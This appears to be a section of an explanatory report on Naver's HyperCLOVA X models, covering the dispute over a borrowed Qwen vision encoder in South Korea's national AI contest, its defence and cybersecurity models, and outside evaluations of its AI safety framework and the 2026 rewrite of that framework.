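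SEED 8B Omni is smaller than 32B Think but can take in and produce text, images and sound. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) explains that Naver Cloud's engineers added codes for pieces of images and sounds to the model's vocabulary, so it predicts the next piece of a picture or a spoken sentence just as it predicts the next word. Separate decoders turn the predicted codes into pixels and sound waves. The main multimodal training stage used 2.3 trillion tokens. Naver calls the results competitive for the model's size, but the scores it published later imply about 48 on KoNET, compared with 75 for 32B Think.

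### A contest for home-built models

Naver entered this work in the Independent AI Foundation Model project, a South Korean science ministry competition meant to reduce the country's reliance on foreign AI. Digital Today reported that entrants were to reach 95% of the performance of leading global models. The ministry wanted domestic models built entirely by their makers, from design to pretraining, and excluded foreign models that a Korean company had fine-tuned. The call for proposals also required entries to be free of licensing problems with other companies' models. People in the industry called this building "from scratch".

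Five teams presented their models in Seoul on 30 December 2025. Accusations of copying soon followed, first against Upstage, a Korean start-up, and then against Naver. Naver's accusers had compared the weights of its vision encoder with those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family and found them almost identical. News stories generally called the Chinese model "Qwen 2.4", but Naver's reports name Qwen2.5-VL.

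The comparison relied on cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For weights *a* and *b* it is

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies each weight by its counterpart in the other model and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for the size of the two lists of weights. The answer is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Training starts from random numbers, so two encoders trained separately end up with different weights even if they have the same design and process images equally well. For two lists of a million unrelated weights centred on zero, the similarity would typically be within about 0.001 of zero.

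The reported cosine similarity between Naver's and Qwen's encoder weights was 99.51%, which corresponds to an angle of less than six degrees. If the two sets of weights have the same overall size, they differ by only about 10% of that size. Such a close match across a whole encoder cannot be a coincidence. It would be expected if Naver had started with Alibaba's weights and trained them further, and Naver's engineers describe training the encoder on Korean signs, landmarks and documents.

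High similarity does not always prove copying. Some groups of weights in a neural network are all close to 1, so two unrelated groups can easily have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each group's average first, and The Asia Business Daily reported that it was also high in Naver's case. Upstage's accusers, by contrast, had misread their statistics, and they apologised after Upstage opened its model to public checking.

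Naver acknowledged using an outside encoder. It said it had chosen a proven one for stability and compatibility with other software, and that it had its own vision technology it could switch to. It compared the language model to a brain and the encoder to an optic nerve, which only carries signals. Its technical reports had been less clear. In them, the engineers wrote that they had adopted Qwen2.5-VL's "architecture" for the encoder, which a reader could take to mean the design without the weights. But the Omni report contained a clue that the encoder was already trained. At one stage the engineers froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only the adapter between them, which would make little sense if the encoder's weights were still random.

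### The argument and the decision

Critics answered that an encoder also picks out what matters in an image, so it does some of the brain's work. Industry sources told The Asia Business Daily that the encoder made up about 12% of the model's parameters. That looks too high, because 12% of 32 billion is 3.8 billion, six times the size of the encoder Naver later built as a replacement. Choi Byungho of Korea University's AI research institute made a better argument, based on the rules. He thought the model was unlikely to qualify under a strict reading of the call for proposals, and attributed this to Naver's choice of what to submit rather than any lack of skill.

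About a week before the decision, a ministry official conceded that the ministry had set no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global standard existed. Naver had also used other foreign technology in its model. Its engineers had adapted the tokenizer from one by OpenAI, replacing the Korean part, and had used a small Qwen model to help select good Korean training documents. The Omni model also used ready-made outside components for sound and for generating images. Few developers build without any such help, so the ministry had to decide how much to allow.

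On 15 January 2026 the ministry said that companies could use open-source designs, but that the minimum condition for an independent model was to "initialize the weights", meaning to start from fresh values, and then train it. Naver had passed the performance tests but failed on independence. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project*, the industry had expected Naver to get through. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, while NC AI, the fifth team, fell short on performance.

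This seems right on the wording of the call, since the rules required a Korean company to do the pretraining and Alibaba had done the encoder's. It is harder to say whether the rule served its purpose. Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, argued in Digital Today that what matters is the legal right and practical ability to modify and run a model. Naver had most of that. Alibaba cannot switch off an encoder running on Naver's computers or see the pictures that pass through it. But Naver still faces the risk of less generous licences for later versions, and it is difficult to find out what the encoder learned from data that Naver never saw. These are small worries for a chatbot. However, Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University pointed out that the government wanted models for critical national infrastructure, and the worries are more serious there.

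Naver's looser definition of sovereignty would have allowed the encoder, but the contest it had entered used a stricter one. Naver also could have replaced the encoder. Because the ministry had planned to eliminate only one team, it reopened a place, but Naver declined to compete for it. By August the fourth team was Motif Technologies, and all four had begun releasing open-weight models, as Lee Na-yeon reported in *개방형 국산 AI 출격* (2026).

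### Naver's own eyes, and the army

Naver nevertheless built the missing part, a vision encoder called HyperCLOVA X CLIP, which it presented on 23 June 2026 in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026). Naver trained the encoder, which has 637 million parameters, from random weights on about 30 billion examples, counting repeats, of pictures paired with Korean and English text. It then attached the encoder to a temporary language model so that the encoder would learn which details a language model needs, such as small print, and later discarded the language model.

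The finished encoder went into SEED 4B, along with an audio encoder that Naver also trained itself. SEED 4B is half the size of 8B Omni but beat it on every image and video test Naver reported. That is good evidence that Naver could do without Alibaba's encoder, although better reasoning training must account for some of the gain, since the biggest improvement was in visual maths. SEED 4B scored higher than Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B on the visual maths test (66.6 to 62.8) but lower on reading documents (92.9 to 95.0). Naver also lists a maths score of 0.10 for Microsoft's much larger Phi-4, which suggests a fault in the test run more than a weak model.

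Naver aimed SEED 4B at defence, where a small model that runs locally is appealing because drones and tactical vehicles have little computing power and military networks often have no outside connection. The demonstrations included marking objects in drone footage, comparing satellite images over time and analysing a war scenario from a map. Han Jung-ho reported in *국방 AX 힘 싣는 네이버클라우드* (2026) that Naver Cloud wants AI agents in use throughout the armed forces by 2030. Naver argued that the military can trust a model only if its maker built it on its own technology, although in January Naver had played down the borrowed encoder by comparing it to an optic nerve.

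The government gave Naver another chance in September 2026, when it chose a 33-member consortium led by Naver Cloud to build a cybersecurity model, as Kim Dong-won reported in *네이버클라우드, 정부 보안 특화 AI 사업자 선정* (2026). The model is meant to have about 700 billion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of them for each token. In parallel, the consortium is developing LG's EXAONE for attack, so that it can learn how intruders behave, and HyperCLOVA X for defence, so that it can learn how to stop them. The consortium has about 830 terabytes of data from sources including power, finance and telecoms companies, and Naver had already begun pretraining on 4,000 of its own Nvidia B200 chips.

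The consortium plans to release the result as open source for commercial use. This would help small Korean security firms, but attackers could also download a model trained to find ways into power grids and banks, and remove any restrictions it has. Anthropic faced the same problem with Claude Mythos 5.1 and limited access to vetted organisations. Open release would look prudent only if Naver withheld the attack model or showed that it adds little to what criminals already have.

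### Dependence, exports and rank

If the test of sovereignty is who could cut Korea off, Nvidia matters far more than Alibaba. Lee Na-yeon's *네이버클라우드, 국내 기업 최초 엔비디아 AI 개발 연합체 참여* (2026) reports that Naver Cloud became the first Korean member of Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, a group that develops open models, in June 2026. Nvidia was already supplying the chips. An Nvidia vice president, Jonathan Cohen, described the collaboration at an event in Seoul in November. According to Kwon Seo-a's *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"* (2026), members share training data, tasks and practice environments, and Naver combines Nvidia's methods and datasets with Korean data to develop HyperCLOVA X. This may well produce better models, but it also makes the next HyperCLOVA X depend on an American company for much more than an image encoder.

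Naver's pitch abroad has moved from models towards the data centres that run them. A Naver Cloud director told Han Jung-ho, in *네이버클라우드 "아시아 대표 AI 팩토리 기업 도약"* (2026), that the company wanted to become Asia's leading operator of "AI factories", large data centres for AI, and then expand worldwide. Park Seo-rin reported in *네이버 "55MW 규모 AI 팩토리, 내년 상반기 상용화"* (2026) that chief executive Choi expects a 55-megawatt AI factory, part of a venture with Nvidia and the investment firm Brookfield, to open for business in the first half of 2027. It is unclear whether any foreign government yet relies on a national model that Naver built, which was the original promise of exporting sovereign AI.

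The models do have a large audience in South Korea. Naver launched AI Tab, an AI search service using a version of HyperCLOVA X adapted for speed and search, in June 2026, and it has passed 10 million users, according to Lee Na-yeon's *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?* (2026). This shows that Naver can reach Koreans with its own model, but they may use the service because it is Naver's search page rather than because of the model.

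There is little independent evidence on how HyperCLOVA X compares with the best American and Chinese models in 2026. Hyun Dae-in's *네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘는다* (2026) looked at a week's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. On 22 June, the ten most used models included six from China, three versions of Anthropic's Claude, and none from Korea. Traffic reflects price and availability as well as quality, and it excludes customers who buy directly from Naver. Still, the absence of Korean models is a poor sign for Naver, which wants to sell its models worldwide.

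Hyun reported that Naver was preparing a HyperCLOVA X with 500 billion parameters for the second half of 2026, to compete with Chinese models on performance for the price. At the end of October, a Naver official would say only that the company was still improving the model and increasing its size, and no release was known by early December. In July, LG had released a larger model, the 750-billion-parameter K-EXAONE 2.0, as an entry in the contest that Naver had left. Lee Na-yeon covered the release in *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 AI 모델 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개* (2026).

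## Outside assessments and the 2026 rewrite of the framework

While Naver was building these models, outsiders compared its 2024 safety framework with those of other companies. The first press coverage was friendly. On the day Naver published the framework, Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* called it the first attempt of its kind in South Korea. Specialists later found that it contained much less than most rival frameworks.

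### Five elements out of nine

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of the safety policies that AI companies have published. Naver's is one of twelve on the list, while some signatories of the Seoul commitments, such as Mistral AI and Zhipu, published none. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR cautions that including a policy on the list does not mean endorsing its substance.

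METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the twelve policies for nine elements and finds five in Naver's. Three of them (deployment safeguards, accountability and a promise to update the policy) are in all twelve policies. The other two are conditions for halting deployment and a schedule for evaluations. Naver's policy lacks capability thresholds, conditions for halting development, and a commitment to test models hard enough to bring out everything they can do. It is also the only one of the twelve with nothing on protecting model weights from theft. Nvidia's policy also has five elements, and the Canadian company Cohere's has four.

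The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories nine days after the February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten had not fulfilled every part of the commitments. The group did not give a grade for Naver in its announcement, but it described risk thresholds as vague across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, so Naver's worst gap was an extreme case of a common problem.

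### Ten per cent from SaferAI

The most detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), came from researchers at SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. It scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria derived from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion scores 0% if the framework doesn't mention it and 100% if the treatment is exemplary. Weighted averages of these scores give four dimension scores, which count equally towards the total.

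| Dimension | Naver | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 7% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 8% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 18% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 10% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Naver came eleventh, ahead of Cohere (8%) and just behind the start-up Magic (11%). It did much better on governance, where it came seventh, ahead of Google DeepMind (12%) and Meta (15%).

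A good part of Naver's total comes from two short passages. One states that the board, or its risk management committee, makes "the final decisions on the matter". Stelling and colleagues gave this 90%, a score that only OpenAI matched for board oversight, because it gives a board committee a clear role in decisions about risk. The criterion is half of the oversight score, which is a fifth of governance, which is a quarter of the total, so it contributes

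0.90 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 ≈ 2.3 percentage points.

The other passage sets the review cycle, "Every 3 months, or when performance increases by 6x". It also scored 90%, with the comment that Naver could have explained what it meant by performance. By the same method, it adds about 1.1 points, and the two passages together account for roughly a third of Naver's ten points.

The researchers gave Naver's promise to "delay deploying AI systems until risks are mitigated" 10% as a policy on pausing, because Naver sets no level of risk at which it would stop developing a model. They gave 0% for measures to keep a model's weights secure and for sharing evaluation results with the public or the authorities.

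These percentages are less harsh than they look, because the researchers call their standard aspirational, and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still score only 54%. They also scored only the frameworks, so Naver gets no credit for safety work described in its technical reports. The scores may also be too generous, because a commitment earns credit whether or not it is well designed or kept. For example, Naver scored 90% for its review cycle, which combines a sixfold trigger that would rarely matter with quarterly reviews whose results it has never published. The scoring also involves some judgement, and the study discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

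Three points separate the bottom three companies, so Naver's exact rank means little. Its distance from the median is more informative, especially since Naver is also near the bottom in METR's simpler count.

### Naver's reasons for a new framework

Naver published *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), or ASF 2.0, on 7 July 2026 and presented it the next day at a forum on AI safety in Seoul. The new version moves the focus from models to the services that use them. According to Lee So-hyun's *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (2026), Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, said Naver now had to combine several models safely in services with tens of millions of users, not just make one model safe.

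Naver gives three reasons for the change. First, it is adding AI throughout its search, shopping and other services, and the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another. Second, a service in 2024 typically sent every request to one large language model, but many services now combine large and small models, some from other companies, and the combination can cause problems. Third, there is a new law.

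The shift may be smaller than it sounds, because the Korean version of Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) already defines "AI systems" to include both models and services. But Naver edited that version after 2024, so it may have added the definition later.

### The AI Basic Act

The law is South Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in the winter of 2024 to 2025. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation by a Georgetown University research centre, gives its starting date as 22 January 2026. *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes duties under the law, including one to notify users of AI-based products. In a matching section of ASF 2.0, Naver promises to tell people when it uses generative AI and to mark output that they could mistake for real content.

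The act also defines high-impact AI as systems that could seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights in certain fields, including healthcare, energy, transport, hiring and lending. It separately requires developers of very large systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The implementing decree sets the threshold for this requirement at 10²⁶ operations of training compute.

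Naver's known models are far below that. The first and largest known training stage of HyperCLOVA X 32B Think took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eightieth of the limit. Even the 500-billion-parameter model that Naver was preparing in 2026 would reach it only after

10²⁶ / (6 × 500 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹³ tokens,

or 33 trillion, and later still if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. For now, then, the act regulates what Naver does with its models in sensitive fields but probably does not require it to check them for dangerous capabilities. Any such checks depend on Naver's own framework.

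### Sorting a service by its risks

ASF 2.0 begins with a grid of nine kinds of risk, formed by applying three aims to each of three groups. The groups are users, other members of society and the "AI service ecosystem", and the aims are to protect life and physical safety, protect economic value and prevent unjust discrimination. The grid is a checklist for reviewers, but Naver gives no examples for its cells. Some cells are easy to illustrate. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine threatens a user's physical safety, and a search tool that buries small shops in its results may harm the ecosystem's economic value, if "ecosystem" includes merchants. The meaning of an ecosystem's physical safety is less clear. Privacy, one of Naver's five AI principles of 2021, has no cell of its own.

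The reviewers then place the service in an impact matrix. Naver uses the term "special domain" for fields where the AI Basic Act recognises high-impact AI, and classes all other fields as general.

| Type of service | Risk level | Naver's response |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High | Impact assessment before launch, safety evaluations after it |
| Special domain, low impact | Notable | Safety measures in advance, suited to the field |
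| General domain, broad scope | Notable | Safety measures in advance, suited to many kinds of use |
| General domain, narrow scope | Low | Safety measures suited to the service, then improvements after launch |

Naver has not published its ratings of particular services, but the matrix is fairly clear in simple cases. For a shopping agent that searches for products and can place orders, reviewers using the grid would consider users who lose money on a bad purchase, merchants whom the agent unfairly ignores, and perhaps unsafe products. Shopping is a general domain. If the agent works across all of Naver's shopping service, its scope is broad and its risk is notable, so the team must build in protections before launch, such as asking the user to confirm each payment. A tool that only summarises reviews of running shoes would be narrow and low-risk, and the team could deal with most problems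 as they appeared.

A service that reads a patient's symptoms and suggests a diagnosis is in the special domain, and a mistake could kill someone. Naver would assess its impact before launch and keep evaluating it afterwards. If the service only reminded patients of their appointments, the impact would be low and the team would just have to prepare suitable safeguards. Under the 2024 matrix, the outcome for a special-purpose system with a high need for guardrails was "do not deploy". In ASF 2.0, the most dangerous kind of service gets the most thorough review, but Naver doesn't say that any result would rule out a launch.

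The matrix is less clear about a general service that few people use but that could hurt them badly, such as a companion chatbot for isolated teenagers. Its narrow scope makes it low-risk in the matrix, but Naver says in the accompanying text that general services with a high expected impact need safety measures in advance. A careful reviewer would follow the text and require those measures.

Naver's staff then evaluate the service's safety. They check whether it works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output, and decide whether it meets the company's safety standards. They repeat the evaluation after launch, using feedback from users. A service that fails presumably has to wait, but Naver does not publish the standards or explain what happens when a service fails to meet them.

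### CHEC 2.0 and the AI Safety Center

Naver puts this into practice through a consultation process called CHEC (Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethical Considerations). It began in 2022 so that teams planning a service could discuss its ethics with specialists. The 2026 version, CHEC 2.0, adds safety and runs from planning to evaluation after launch. Naver had promised at the end of the edited 2024 framework to build the framework into CHEC, and it has now done so. Lee So-hyun reported that Naver had already used CHEC 2.0 on AI Tab, from design to launch, but Naver has not said what that review found or changed.

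Oversight has three layers. The service teams follow the framework in their daily work. The risk management working group and the AI Safety Center, which Naver set up in March 2026 under its chief corporate responsibility officer, form the layer above them. The board or its risk management committee still makes the final decisions.

The new centre is the clearest improvement in ASF 2.0. Unlike the Future AI Center, it works only on safety and is separate from the teams that build the models. Naver says it is independent, but assigns it to guide, support and train those teams, with no stated power to stop a launch. As in 2024, the framework has no criteria for which problems must go to the board.

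### What Naver left out

| | 2024 framework | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main focus | AI systems, chiefly models | Services, including the models in them |
| Loss of control | One of two main risks | Not mentioned |
| Misuse | Includes biochemical weapons | Becomes part of the nine-cell grid, with no mention of weapons |
| Timing of reviews | Every three months, or at a sixfold rise in performance | Before and after launch, at no fixed interval |
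| Strictest outcome | Do not deploy | Impact assessment, then continued evaluation |
| Specialist body | Future AI Center, which also develops AI | AI Safety Center, which works only on safety |
| Public reporting | General descriptions | Regular publications, such as a safety progress report |

A biochemical attack would fit the cell for the life and physical safety of members of society, so a careful reviewer could still consider it. Loss of control is harder to place in the grid. Naver comes closest to addressing it near the end, where it says that AI agents now reason and act on their own within limits set by users, and that it will examine any new risks this brings.

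Naver has not made clear whether ASF 2.0 replaces the 2024 framework, so it is uncertain whether the old safeguards still apply. Replacement seems more likely, but only because of the new version's number and because Naver now calls the earlier document "ASF Beta". The 2024 framework was still on Naver's website in August 2026, in a copy that Naver had edited since March. If both are in force, the quarterly reviews should be continuing.

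ASF 2.0 brings Naver closer to its 2024 Seoul commitments on roles and public reporting, but moves it further away on severe risks. Naver still has no measurable thresholds, and it has dropped the explicit option of withholding a dangerous system. Naver describes the 2024 text as its framework for the risks of frontier models, and ASF 2.0 has no equivalent. Read alone, the new document does not meet the commitments.

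It is also doubtful whether ASF 2.0 covers Naver's defence models. Naver presented SEED 4B for military use two weeks before the rewrite, yet the document does not mention defence. CHEC 2.0 applies across the company, so it could in principle cover a military service. But the special domain depends on the AI Basic Act, which exempts AI used solely for defence or national security. Read literally, the framework could place a model that marks targets in drone footage in the general domain, which also includes the shopping agent. Evaluating defence models after launch is also difficult, because Naver may have no access to a model on a closed military network. The same problem affects its open-weight models.

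There is a good case for paying more attention to services. Most of the harm Naver is likely to cause today would come from bad medical advice, unfair rankings or mistaken purchases, and a review of the model alone would miss much of it. A service review also covers models Naver buys or borrows from others. HyperCLOVA X is probably well behind the world's best models, so it may add little to what someone trying to make a weapon can already get elsewhere.

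None of this explains why Naver had to drop the quarterly checks on models instead of keeping them alongside the added service reviews. If a model can help someone make a nerve agent, that ability carries over to every service that uses it and every downloaded copy, and testing the model once is easier than finding the problem separately in each service. Naver is also building larger models, including one for cybersecurity that its consortium plans to release openly.

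There has been little outside reaction to the change. Lee So-hyun reported Naver's explanation without comment from critics. The METR and SaferAI comparisons both predate the rewrite, so SaferAI's 10% score applies only to the 2024 text. On the same criteria, ASF 2.0 would probably gain points for its dedicated safety centre and lose most of the points Naver earned for its review schedule.
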